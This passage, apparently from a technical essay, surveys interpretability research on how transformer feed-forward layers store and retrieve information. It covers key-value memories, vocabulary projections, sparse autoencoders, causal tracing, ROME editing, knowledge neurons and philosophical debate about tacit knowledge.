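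An input embedding table can't hold a pattern like "text about television shows", which depends on many tokens at once. A key is a single direction in the space of hidden states, so it can detect this pattern only if the attention and feed-forward layers below produce a hidden state that points that way whenever the text is about television. Keys in the first layers depend much less on earlier computation. The token embedding of "substitutes" is still a large part of the residual stream there, so a key can detect the word by matching its embedding.

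One reason for caution about the labels is that similar texts tend to have similar hidden states, so the 25 prefixes closest to a direction aren't a random draw of sentences, even if the direction is random. Geva and colleagues' argument that three matching prefixes would be unlikely applies only to a random draw.

The other reason is that 25 prefixes are a tiny fraction of more than 100 million. In a separate measurement on 4,000 prefixes, between 10% and 50% of a layer's memories had a coefficient above zero on a typical input, so the average key is active on a large share of text. The labels describe only the inputs on which it is most active.

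Haider, Farooq and colleagues (2024), in *Looking into Black Box Code Language Models*, repeated the analysis on two code models with 2.7 billion parameters each and found the same general pattern. Keys in the lower layers responded to keywords and short fixed sequences, while keys in the higher layers responded to constructs such as iterators. When they switched off the keys that responded most strongly to a topic, such as the Python library numpy, the models became much worse at predicting code that uses the library but changed little on other code. This shows that the models rely on those keys for that topic, which the lists of prefixes can't show by themselves.

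### What the values add

A value has no input of its own, so nobody can interpret it by looking for the text that activates it. Geva and colleagues instead multiplied each value by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. They then compared the value's top word with the word that followed the text that most strongly activated the matching key. For example, if a key responds to "owing in large", the top word for its value should be "part".

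The two words almost never agreed in layers 1 to 10, but the agreement rate began to rise at layer 11 and reached 3.5%. Picking one of about 270,000 words at random would agree 0.0004% of the time, though always guessing "the" would do far better. The 100 values that gave the highest probability to a single word are more convincing evidence. Of these, 97 were in layers 11 to 16, and 46 agreed with at least one of their key's top 50 prefixes. The value with the top word "part" was right for 92% of its prefixes, and another with the top word "line" was right for 84%, in phrases such as "ship of the line".

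Even in the upper layers, a single memory usually does not determine a layer's top word. In at least about 68% of cases, the top word of the layer's output was not the top word of any of its memories, as with "bank" in the example above. In the cases where a memory's top word did match the layer's, 60% of the words were common ones such as "the" or "of", and 43% of the inputs had fewer than five tokens. Geva and colleagues suggest that individual memories may store very common continuations directly. Rarer ones seem to need hundreds of memories together, so searching a layer for the one neuron that holds a given fact may often fail.

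The analysis of the values also has a problem, because the model learns its unembedding matrix to score the output of the last layer, but the analysis applies it to weights in all the other layers. If a value in layer 3 gives a meaningless list of words, it may store nothing useful, or it may store something that layer 4 can use but the unembedding matrix can't reveal. Geva and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and suggest that lower layers may not work in the same space as the output. They add that simple lookups and additions wouldn't produce such a change of space, so attention may be involved.

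Measurements in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) support that suggestion. Oskin trained several 12-layer models about the size of GPT-2 small, converted each feed-forward layer's output into vocabulary scores, and calculated the angle between these scores and the model's final scores. An angle of 0° means the same prediction, and 90° means no relation. The angle stayed near 85° through most of the network and fell to about 55° over the last four layers.

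Oskin's explanation is that attention averages vectors from different positions, which would mix together any predictions of the next word that those vectors already contained. To test this, he rotated the vectors that attention mixes by 10° towards the directions that the unembedding matrix reads. This harmed the model's predictions 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. When he left out the mixing across positions, the two kinds of rotation did about equal harm. His explanation would account for why the lower layers keep their contents in a form that doesn't translate into words. The evidence comes from small models that he trained himself, and larger ones may be different.

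### The case that the weights are about words after all

An angle near 85° rules out a close match with the model's final prediction, but a layer could still add information about words without predicting any of them. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, using a looser criterion than agreement on the next word. They sampled ten values per layer from the Wikipedia model and from GPT-2, listed the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each value, and asked annotators for themes that at least four of those tokens shared. One value in GPT-2 gives high scores to "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi", and another to "which", "whose" and "whom".

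| Vectors | Tokens that fit a theme, Wikipedia model | Tokens that fit a theme, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single values | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

These figures leave out themes that consist only of punctuation or very common words. The values clearly outscored random vectors in both lower and upper layers. This is consistent with the near-zero agreement in the earlier study, because a value that raises the scores of twenty words for food and drink has a theme even if the next word in the text that most strongly activates its key is "the".

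Algebra explains how such a value can affect a prediction. If e_w is the unembedding vector of word w, then adding m_i v_i to the hidden state multiplies the word's probability, before rescaling, by

exp(m_i × (e_w · v_i))

The dot product e_w · v_i is the same for every text, but the coefficient m_i depends on the text. A memory can therefore make a whole group of words somewhat more likely without making any of them the most likely next word.

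Their data also suggest that feed-forward layers mostly work by raising the score of the word that wins. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they looked at cases where a word rose to first place and stayed there through the last layer. The ten strongest memories in the layer gave these words an average score of 1.3, compared with 0.1 for words that lost first place. The earlier study suggested that feed-forward layers might veto the leading word. This result counts against that idea, except in the last layers, where some memories strongly push the leading word down.

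The word lists also predict the effect of changing a coefficient. Geva and colleagues picked ten values whose top words were positive or polite, such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their coefficients at 3. On prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Perplexity rose from 21.7 to 25.3, which means the model's predictions became somewhat worse. The drop in toxicity is evidence that the lists describe a real effect of the values. But the researchers held the coefficients high regardless of the text, so it isn't evidence that the model normally uses these ten values to stay polite.

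The last row of the table is harder to explain. The model adds values to the residual stream only as a sum, so later layers never receive one value alone. In GPT-2, the words for that sum showed fewer themes than the words for random vectors. Either the sum carries several themes that mask one another in a list of 30 tokens, or much of what the layer writes isn't about particular words.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, took the vocabulary-based view furthest and applied it to all the weights of a transformer, including the keys and the attention matrices. Their starting point is an identity. Let E be the embedding matrix, with one column per token, and let E′ be a matrix for which E E′ is the identity matrix. Then

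x · k = (x E) · (k E′ᵀ)

The left side compares an input with a key in the model's own space of, say, 1,024 dimensions. The right side compares two lists of 50,257 numbers, one per token, so one can describe the match between input and key as a match between weighted lists of tokens. The identity holds for any key, though, so it leaves open whether the lists mean anything. (In practice they use E in place of E′ᵀ, because the top tokens in the exact version don't represent the key well. The equation is then only approximate.)

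The paper's most striking evidence comes from comparing versions of BERT, an older Google model, that differ only in their random starting weights. Comparing the raw weights of each layer in one version with those of each layer in another showed no visible pattern. After translation into token scores, each layer tended to match the layer at the same position in the other version. If the lower layers had nothing to do with the vocabulary, the translation should not have helped there.

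Other results are weaker. In GPT-2 medium, a key and its value shared at least 15 of their top 100 tokens in only about 5% of pairs. That is far more than chance would produce, but the published examples come from that 5%. Dar and colleagues also used the vocabulary to convert hidden states from GPT-2 medium into inputs for the last layers of a smaller GPT-2 that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Three of 11 attempts reached about 70% accuracy, and the others did no better than guessing.

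They also examined how the weights of the smaller model changed when they trained it to classify the reviews. The changes in the keys, but not those in the values, often translated into tokens such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This fits poorly with the vocabulary-based view, which started with the values. They accept that reading weights through the vocabulary "does not preclude other factors from being involved".

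If this view is right, feed-forward weights store much that the embedding table lacks, but they store it as relations between tokens. Much of the model's knowledge would then be expressed in terms of the table's embeddings. The evidence supports this for a large minority of individual value vectors, and is strongest for the upper layers.

### Adding a capital city

Feed-forward layers can also perform word2vec-style vector arithmetic. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" and used the logit lens to read the residual stream as words after each layer. For this question, the top word was "Poland" after layer 18 and "Warsaw" after the feed-forward part of layer 19.

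They saved the vector that this feed-forward layer had added, then ran the model on unrelated nonsense text such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free", which it would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the outputs of feed-forward layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, the model favoured "Beijing" instead. They did the same with one vector for capitalising words and one for putting verbs into the past tense.

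| Task | Correct word becomes the top word |
|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% |
| Lower case to capitals | 53.5% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% |

These rates are modest, but the correct word usually moved up in the model's ranking. For capital cities, its average position rose from about 10th to 3rd. In 37% of the country cases, the vector had no real effect. The method works only for relations in which each item has one partner, as each country has one capital. Old word vectors had the same limitation. In GPT-J, a larger model, the effect was strong for capital letters and smaller for the other two tasks.

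Merullo and colleagues present this as a function, "get the capital", that the feed-forward layer applies to whatever country is in the residual stream. The inserted vector is the same for China as for Poland, so it can't contain the pairing of China with Beijing. That pairing must come from the hidden state for "China" or from the way the model arranges its word vectors. In GPT-2 the embedding table is also the unembedding matrix, so the table could well hold part of the relation, and the feed-forward layer would supply only the shared step from countries to capitals.

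The feed-forward layers seem to matter most for knowledge from training. When the answer was in the prompt, removing some of the middle and upper feed-forward layers did comparatively little harm, presumably because attention could copy the answer.

A hidden state for "boat" has to carry facts about the token itself, such as its first letter and lower case, as well as the word's meaning. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) argues that word2vec-style arithmetic works only within the part of the hidden state that encodes meaning. It also describes a separate part where similar arithmetic works for spelling, such as finding a word's first letter. Raw hidden states mix the two, which may be one reason for the low success rates above.

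### Neurons with several meanings

All of these methods treat a single key or value as having its own meaning. The main objection is that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as the average of 3.6 patterns per key suggests. One key in layer 5 of the Wikipedia model responds to text ending in "press", whether the text is about pressing a button, the news media or a wrestling hold. Those texts at least share a word, but other neurons respond to topics with nothing in common.

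Combinations of neurons let a network distinguish more things than it has neurons. Suppose one neuron is active for cooking and law, and another for law and football. Only text about law activates both, so the pair can distinguish all three topics even though neither neuron represents just one. If a network works this way, its meaningful units would be directions across many neurons, and a list of the texts that activate one neuron most strongly would show only part of what that neuron does.

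Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover those directions. A transcoder is similar, but it learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from its input, using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is in effect a replacement key-value layer whose training encourages features with one meaning each. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) compared both with the raw neurons, which most earlier studies of this kind had not done.

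Their five models include GPT-2 and newer ones such as Llama-3.1-8B, and many newer models have a gated feed-forward layer called SwiGLU. It has a third matrix, so each memory has two vectors to compare with the input:

m_i = (x · g_i) × Swish(x · k_i)

Swish(z) is z / (1 + exp(−z)), a smooth version of ReLU. The output is still a weighted sum of values, so the key-value description still applies, but the coefficient can now be well below zero. With x = (1, 1), k = (1, 0) and g = (0, −1), Swish(1) is 0.73 and the coefficient is −0.73, so the layer subtracts 0.73 times the value. If the value's top words are "coffee" and "tea", this makes those words less likely. The value alone therefore doesn't determine whether its top words become more or less likely.

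Ye and colleagues scored all the methods with SAEBench, a set of automatic tests for features. These are results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, where the feed-forward layer has 9,216 neurons:

| Test | Raw neurons | Ten most active neurons only | Sparse autoencoder | Transcoder | Random network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for known properties | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.798 |
| Automatic description | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.679 |
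| Separating correlated properties | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.004 |
| Splitting of simple concepts (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.007 |
| Share of the layer's output reproduced | 1.000 | 0.160 | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 |

The probing test measures how well a classifier can predict a property such as sentiment from a few features. In the automatic description test, a language model summarises what activates a feature, then uses the summary to predict where the feature will be active in new text. The third test measures whether different features represent properties that often occur together, such as gender and profession. Most differences between methods are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and Ye and colleagues call the third test highly unstable.

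They conclude that raw neurons are nearly as interpretable as the trained features. But in the last column, a network with random weights scores 0.798 on probing, only slightly below the trained model's raw neurons. Random layers still pass on information about which tokens are in the text, and that may be enough to guess the sentiment. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence that the feed-forward weights have stored anything.

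Automatic description separates the methods more clearly. Raw neurons score 0.031 above the random network, and the sparse autoencoder scores 0.103 above it. Keeping only the ten most active neurons closes most of the gap between the two. Llama-3.1-8B shows the same pattern, with scores of 0.656 for the random network, 0.751 for raw neurons, 0.807 for the top ten and 0.817 for the sparse autoencoder. So a neuron is easier to describe when its weaker activity is ignored. But in Gemma the ten most active neurons account for only 16% of the variation in the layer's output, so most of what the layer does remains undescribed.

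One of the researchers also looked at 50 features of each kind without knowing which kind each one was. Among the raw neurons, 36 had no clear pattern, 6 responded to surface features such as a particular word, and 8 responded to a broader concept. The sparse autoencoder's figures were 35, 6 and 9. Only 23 of the transcoder's features had no clear pattern, but most of the additional patterns were surface ones. In the 2020 study, every key had at least one pattern, but that study used a different model and counted a pattern if it appeared in just three of 25 prefixes. The newer count suggests that many of those keys would have failed a stricter test.

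Most of the trained features don't correspond to individual neurons. Ye and colleagues compared the values with the transcoder's output directions and found a near-exact counterpart for only 5.7% of the neurons and nothing similar for 41%. Of the transcoder's features, 66% had no similar neuron, but a fair number of those still represented recognisable concepts. The transcoder may have separated meanings that the neurons mix together, as expected if the objection is right. Or it may have produced features that the layer doesn't use, since sparse autoencoders find interpretable features even in random networks. Ye and colleagues say they can't tell from their analysis which explanation is right.

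One test in SAEBench checks whether editing features can change one attribute the model gives for an entity, such as Japan's capital, without changing others, such as its continent. The other attributes nearly always stayed the same, but the intended change succeeded in only about 1% of cases for raw neurons and 0.2% for the sparse autoencoder. Raising ten coefficients was enough to make GPT-2 more polite, but finding features whose labels fit a fact didn't give Ye and colleagues a way to change that fact.

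## Changing weights to find where facts are stored

Researchers can also change a fact without starting from labelled features. They take a fact that the model gets right, look for the hidden states its answer depends on, and rewrite the weights that produce those states. These edits often succeed, but it's much less clear that they show where the model stored the original fact, because edits also succeed in layers where the search finds little trace of it.

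### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to measure how much each hidden state contributes to the recall of a fact. A fact here has a subject (the Space Needle), a relation (is in downtown) and an object (Seattle). The method runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save all its hidden states.
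2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the token embeddings of the subject, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model loses track of the subject and will usually answer wrongly.
3. In the restored run, they repeat the corrupted run but replace one hidden state, at one position and one layer, with the saved clean one. Everything after that runs as normal.

With P for the probability of "Seattle" in each run, the two quantities of interest are

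total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

In one published example with a similar prompt, the probability is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring a state raised the probability to 0.4, it would recover 43% of what the noise removed.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the correct answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring states just before the answer recovered a lot of that probability, as expected, since the model is about to produce the word there. More surprisingly, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject also helped. Restoring one hidden state there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the outputs of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

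These states work even though the subject's token embeddings are still noisy. So by the middle of the network, a hidden state contains much of what the model needs for its answer, and that information no longer has to come from the embeddings.

But a clean hidden state also carries the subject's identity, so restoring it might only give the later layers the identity of the building, from which they could retrieve the city. Meng and colleagues tested this by restoring a state while holding the feed-forward outputs at that position at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs. The low states therefore seem to depend on further processing by the middle feed-forward layers. Holding the attention outputs fixed did not produce this pattern.

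From this they proposed that middle feed-forward layers take in a subject and output its properties, which attention later copies to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting one association in a matrix

To test the proposal, Meng and colleagues wrote false facts into a single feed-forward layer with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). Geva and colleagues had given each neuron its own key and value, but in ROME the key k is the whole list of memory coefficients that the layer computes for a subject, and the value v is the layer's whole output. The layer's second weight matrix, W, turns k into v. In GPT-2 XL, k has 6,400 numbers and v has 1,600.

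One matrix can store many such pairs. A column v times a row kᵀ gives a matrix, and adding up one of these per pair gives

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + … + vₙkₙᵀ

Looking up the first key then returns

W k₁ = v₁(k₁ · k₁) + v₂(k₂ · k₁) + … + vₙ(kₙ · k₁)

If all keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, every term but the first is zero and the result is exactly v₁. If the keys overlap, the result is a mix of v₁ and the other values.

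Training doesn't build W by adding up a list, so ROME assumes something weaker, that W is the best overall fit to the pairs it has to store. With the keys as the columns of K and the values as the columns of V, the least-squares fit satisfies

W C = V Kᵀ, where C = K Kᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while returning exactly the new value v* for the subject's key k*. A constraint of this kind adds one term, with an unknown column Λ:

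Ŵ C = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second and multiplying by the inverse of C gives the edit, and requiring Ŵ k* = v* gives Λ:

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Λ = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The change to the weights is "rank-one", meaning it is a single column times a single row. For any other key k, the layer's output changes by Λ times the number (C⁻¹k*) · k, so an edit leaves the output for another subject unchanged only when that number is zero.

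A two-by-two matrix is enough to show this. Its first output number counts towards "Paris" and its second towards "Rome", and it stores the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, both with the value (1, 0). The edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, so its new value v* is (0, 1). We consider two cases, and the Eiffel Tower's key is (1, 0) in both. The Louvre's key is (0, 1) in the first case, at right angles to the Eiffel Tower's key, and (0.6, 0.8) in the second, where the two keys overlap.

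| Case | Rows of the matrix | Output for the Eiffel Tower | Output for the Louvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys, before | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Separate keys, after | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Overlapping keys, before | (1, 0.5) and (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Overlapping keys, edit without C | (0, 0.5) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| Overlapping keys, edit with C | (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |

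In every case Λ is (−1, 1), the step from Paris to Rome. With separate keys, the edit leaves the Louvre in Paris. With overlapping keys and no C in the formula, the edit moves the Louvre by 0.6 of that step, because the two keys have a dot product of 0.6. This is far enough to put it in Rome as well. Including C changes the row (1, 0) in the edit to (1, −0.75). The dot product of this row with the Louvre's key is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the Louvre stays in Paris.

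That only works because there are two subjects and two dimensions. If we add Notre-Dame with the key (0.8, 0.6), the last edit changes its output from (1.1, 0) to (0.75, 0.35). Paris still scores highest, but by a smaller margin. Including Notre-Dame in C would only spread the damage among the subjects, because the outputs for two independent keys fully determine a two-by-two matrix. A layer of GPT-2 XL has room for 6,400 independent keys, and Meng and colleagues' test set has 20,391 subjects. They estimate C from Wikipedia text, so the formula protects directions that are common in ordinary text but doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will stay unchanged.

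### How well the edits work

ROME gets the key by running the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject, then averaging the coefficients at the subject's last token. The theory determines where to make the edit, and ROME finds the value to put there by optimisation. It searches for a vector that makes the model give the desired answer when the vector replaces the layer's output, with a penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Eiffel Tower is a".

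The test set, CounterFact, has 21,919 records of false statements that models find unlikely. These are the results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 of them:

| Method | New answer beats the old one | Same, with the prompt reworded | Similar subjects keep their right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

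After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. The edit did not change its answer about Robert Millikan, another physicist, whose field it had already wrongly given as astronomy. A rival method made the model repeat the word "medicine" over and over. ROME had milder side effects. Fifteen volunteers judged that its text fitted the new fact better than text from a constrained form of fine-tuning but was somewhat less fluent.

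Edits generalised best at the subject's last token and at layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues take this agreement as evidence that facts are stored in those layers. Their later method, MEMIT, spreads an edit over several layers, and *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it as effective for up to 10,000 facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) repeated the tracing on a two-layer toy model, where the first feed-forward layer also scored higher than the second.

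### Knowledge neurons

An earlier proposal located facts more narrowly still. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for the individual feed-forward neurons behind a fact in BERT, which fills in blanks such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". A neuron with normal coefficient w gets the score

score = w × ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα

where P is the probability of the right answer as a function of that coefficient, P′ is its slope, and α runs from zero to one. For a single neuron the integral works out to P(w) − P(0), the amount of probability that disappears when that neuron goes to zero.

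For each of 27,738 facts, the researchers collected several differently worded prompts and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them. This left 4.13 neurons per fact on average, which is weak evidence about the model because they had adjusted the cut-off until the average fell between two and five. The overlaps are more informative. Two facts shared 1.23 neurons on average if they had the same relation, and 0.09 if they had different relations.

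Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their coefficients raised it by 31%. Switching off neurons chosen only for being very active lowered it by 1.5%. Dai and colleagues then tried to replace facts by subtracting the word embedding of the old answer from the neurons' values and adding eight times the embedding of the new one. The new answer came first in 34.4% of cases, but never did when they edited random neurons instead. This result fits the view that values promote words, since the edit writes word embeddings directly into the values.

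Meng and colleagues found that Dai and colleagues' method barely worked on GPT-2 XL. The new answer was more likely than the old one in 28.7% of cases, against 22.2% with no edit. The two groups also reached different conclusions about where facts are stored. Dai and colleagues found most of their neurons in BERT's top layers, but they only looked at the position of the blank, where the model has to produce the answer, so they couldn't have found an earlier step at the subject.

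### Tracing barely predicts where to edit

Meng and colleagues found that tracing and editing agree when results are averaged over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether they also agree for individual facts. If they do, an edit at layer 6 should work better for a fact that tracing locates in layer 6 than for one it locates in layer 17.

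The researchers took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the feed-forward layers in windows of five, then applied ROME at nine layers. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, meaning that stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. The edit layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, well outside the layers people usually edit.

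Most of that 94.7% probably reflects one bad layer, since ROME averaged above 96% success at every layer except the last. This left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also repeated the analysis with other measures of success, other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across the different goals and methods, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing never added more than 3.2%.

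Tracing results helped most on an unusual task designed to resemble tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's embeddings. Even on that task, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose the layer.

Their explanation is that an edit can override what other layers contribute. All layers add to the same residual stream, so a strong enough vector from one layer can outweigh what five or ten others have added. They state the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." The first half is close to what Meng and colleagues had conjectured for the middle layers. But if ROME works at almost any layer, a successful edit at layer 18 is little evidence that the fact was stored there.

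Hase and colleagues see tracing as a way to answer a separate question, namely which hidden states carry the information. They also credit it with identifying the subject's last token as a good place to edit.

### Grammar has its neurons too

Another way to test the idea is to apply the same tools to grammar instead of facts. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched BERT for the neurons behind agreement between words such as "those" and "horses". They found one neuron for the plural, which the search picked out in every word pair with "these" or "those", and another for the singular.

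Switching off the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of other plural words, such as "both" and "several", that weren't used to find the neuron. It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural ("scattered rioting" is fine) but usually stands before plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words occur together rather than the grammatical rule. The effect was usually too small to change the model's choice between the right and the wrong form, which flipped in at most 5.2% of cases.

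The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, and there were just as few of them. This undermines any argument that facts must have a special store because only a few neurons are involved. Feed-forward layers could still hold facts, since one layer could hold both facts and grammatical habits.

Niu and colleagues also tried ROME on harder tests. After they edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome". But it completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", and still gave Ottawa as the capital of Canada. When they changed the person to see about a toothache from a dentist to a lawyer, the model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They conclude that the weights hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

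The algebra above predicts both failures. ROME changes the layer's response to one key, the one for "Canada". The prompt "Rome is the capital of" doesn't contain "Canada", so the model doesn't compute that key before it has to answer. "Tooth pain" ends in a different token from "toothache" and will have a different key. Meng and colleagues had already reported the first limitation, and wrote that the two directions of a fact need two edits. So I read these results as good evidence that the model stores facts in one direction and under one name at a time, though whether that counts as "knowledge" depends on how the word is defined.

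A more practical worry is that editing a fact often doesn't change what the model says about facts that follow from it. Niu and colleagues cite a test by Yao and colleagues in which an edit moved Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard. The model should then say that he studied in Boston rather than Dublin. Editing methods passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with 90% for tests that only reworded the edited fact.

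### Attention's part in recall

ROME edits only feed-forward weights, but the tracing results indicated that attention moves the answer to the end of the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) studied that step by blocking attention between chosen positions. Information from the relation reaches the final position before information from the subject. Meanwhile, early feed-forward layers add many attributes to the hidden state at the subject's last token. For the Space Needle, these might include its city, height and architect. Attention heads at the final position then extract the attribute that matches the relation.

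The study found that those heads do more than copy, because their own weights often map subjects to attributes. If so, part of the fact is in the attention weights, and a search limited to feed-forward layers would miss it.

The balance may also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) ran similar tests on several families. In models based on Qwen, Alibaba's open series, early attention layers contributed more at the subject's last token than feed-forward layers, the reverse of the GPT-2 result. The paper also criticises the test in which researchers hold one component at its corrupted value, because it did not suppress attention's influence enough. Some of the evidence for the special role of feed-forward layers may therefore be an artefact of the method.

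### Roles that shift during training

These studies all examine a finished model, whereas *Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) follows OLMo-7B, an open model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, through 40 training snapshots and the final version. It uses 160 facts, such as the capitals of countries and the directors of films. For each token in a sentence, it traces the model's output back through the network and keeps every component whose contribution is above a threshold. This method takes less compute than causal tracing but gives weaker evidence, because it follows contributions without changing any internal state.

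Some heads helped with tokens of every kind, others only with the answers to one relation, and the narrowest only with the answer to a single fact. The number of heads with any role rose from 113 to 423 during training. From one snapshot to the next, heads with a general role kept it 95% of the time, while heads specific to one fact kept that role 48% of the time. Most of the fact-specific heads that changed either stopped contributing or began to help with a whole relation.

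Only about a fifth of the fact-specific heads were the same in the last snapshot and the final model. The last snapshot came after 838 billion tokens of training and the final model after 2.7 trillion, so this turnover was not necessarily rapid.

Feed-forward layers appeared to change roles far less than the heads did, and most kept a general role throughout. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may be an artefact of treating each layer as one unit. A layer contains thousands of neurons, so as a whole it will contribute to almost everything. Individual neurons could have changed roles just as often as the heads did.

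So the place where a model handles a fact can move while its answer stays correct, and a map made from one snapshot of the model may not hold for a later one.

### Changed here, passing through here, stored only here

Much of the dispute comes from treating three claims as one. The easiest to establish is that editing a layer can change a fact, and ROME shows this for nearly every layer of GPT-J. This does not show where the fact was stored before the edit.

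Causal tracing supports the claim that information needed for a fact passes through a particular hidden state. For the average fact in GPT-2 XL, it passes through the middle layers at the subject's last token. But a hidden state contains what all earlier layers have added, so tracing it doesn't show which layer supplied the information. When researchers trace feed-forward outputs, they restore several adjacent layers together, so the result can't single out one matrix.

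Nobody in this debate has shown that a model stores a fact in one place only. Showing this would require removing some weights and finding that the fact is gone under every wording, unrelated facts survive, and removing other weights doesn't have the same effect. Switching off knowledge neurons comes closest, but it lowers the right answer's probability by less than a third. Such a place also may not have to exist, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models without feed-forward layers still stored facts.

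Even the weakest of these claims shows that the embedding table alone doesn't determine a model's answer, because ROME changes the answer without changing any row of the table.

### Is this tacit knowledge?

Philosophers have asked what a network would need inside it before anyone could say that it knows a rule or a fact. In 1990 Martin Davies proposed a middle ground between a rule written out in a database and behaviour that merely happens to fit the rule. A system has tacit knowledge, on his account, if it meets three conditions:

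- Its inputs and outputs have meanings (semantic description).
- One inner mechanism is responsible for all the input-output pairs that share a pattern of meaning (causal systematicity).
- The inputs that belong together have some property in common that sends them to that mechanism (syntactic structure).

A system that had memorised "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "To see the Eiffel Tower, go to Paris" as two unrelated strings would behave correctly but fail the second condition. Researchers can detect this by intervening, because changing one memorised string would change how the system completes only that sentence, while changing a shared mechanism would change both completions.

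Davies thought that neural networks couldn't meet the third condition. A network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there would be no common property for the mechanism to respond to. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, replies that the representations don't need to match exactly. It is enough if inputs with similar meanings have similar vectors, which then lead to similar processing, and she attributes this similarity to the embedding layer. For causal systematicity she relies on ROME, where an edit made with one sentence carries over to rewordings of it and mostly doesn't affect other subjects, as expected if one mechanism handles all the wordings.

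A token embedding doesn't contain information about the context, as she says a word embedding does. Correcting this helps her in one respect. "Coffee" after a space has the same row of the table in both of Davies's phrases, so the two uses share an identical property at the input. They become different in the hidden states. Token embeddings help less with paraphrases in different words, because similar meanings are brought together mostly in later layers.

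The strongest objection is that successful edits don't show that the model's original answers had a common cause. ROME inserts a vector optimised to produce the new answer, so if that answer then appears under many wordings, the inserted association is a common cause of the new answers only. Hase and colleagues' results further weaken the evidence from editing, since edits also succeed at layers where tracing finds little of the fact. Budding acknowledges the problem and suggests that the common cause may extend over several layers, in which case tracing would find only part of it.

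Evidence from weakening an existing fact would suit her argument better, because it doesn't add anything new to the model. Dai and colleagues did this by switching off neurons they had chosen for contributing strongly to the right answer across different wordings. The effect was only moderate, so these neurons can be at most part of the mechanism.

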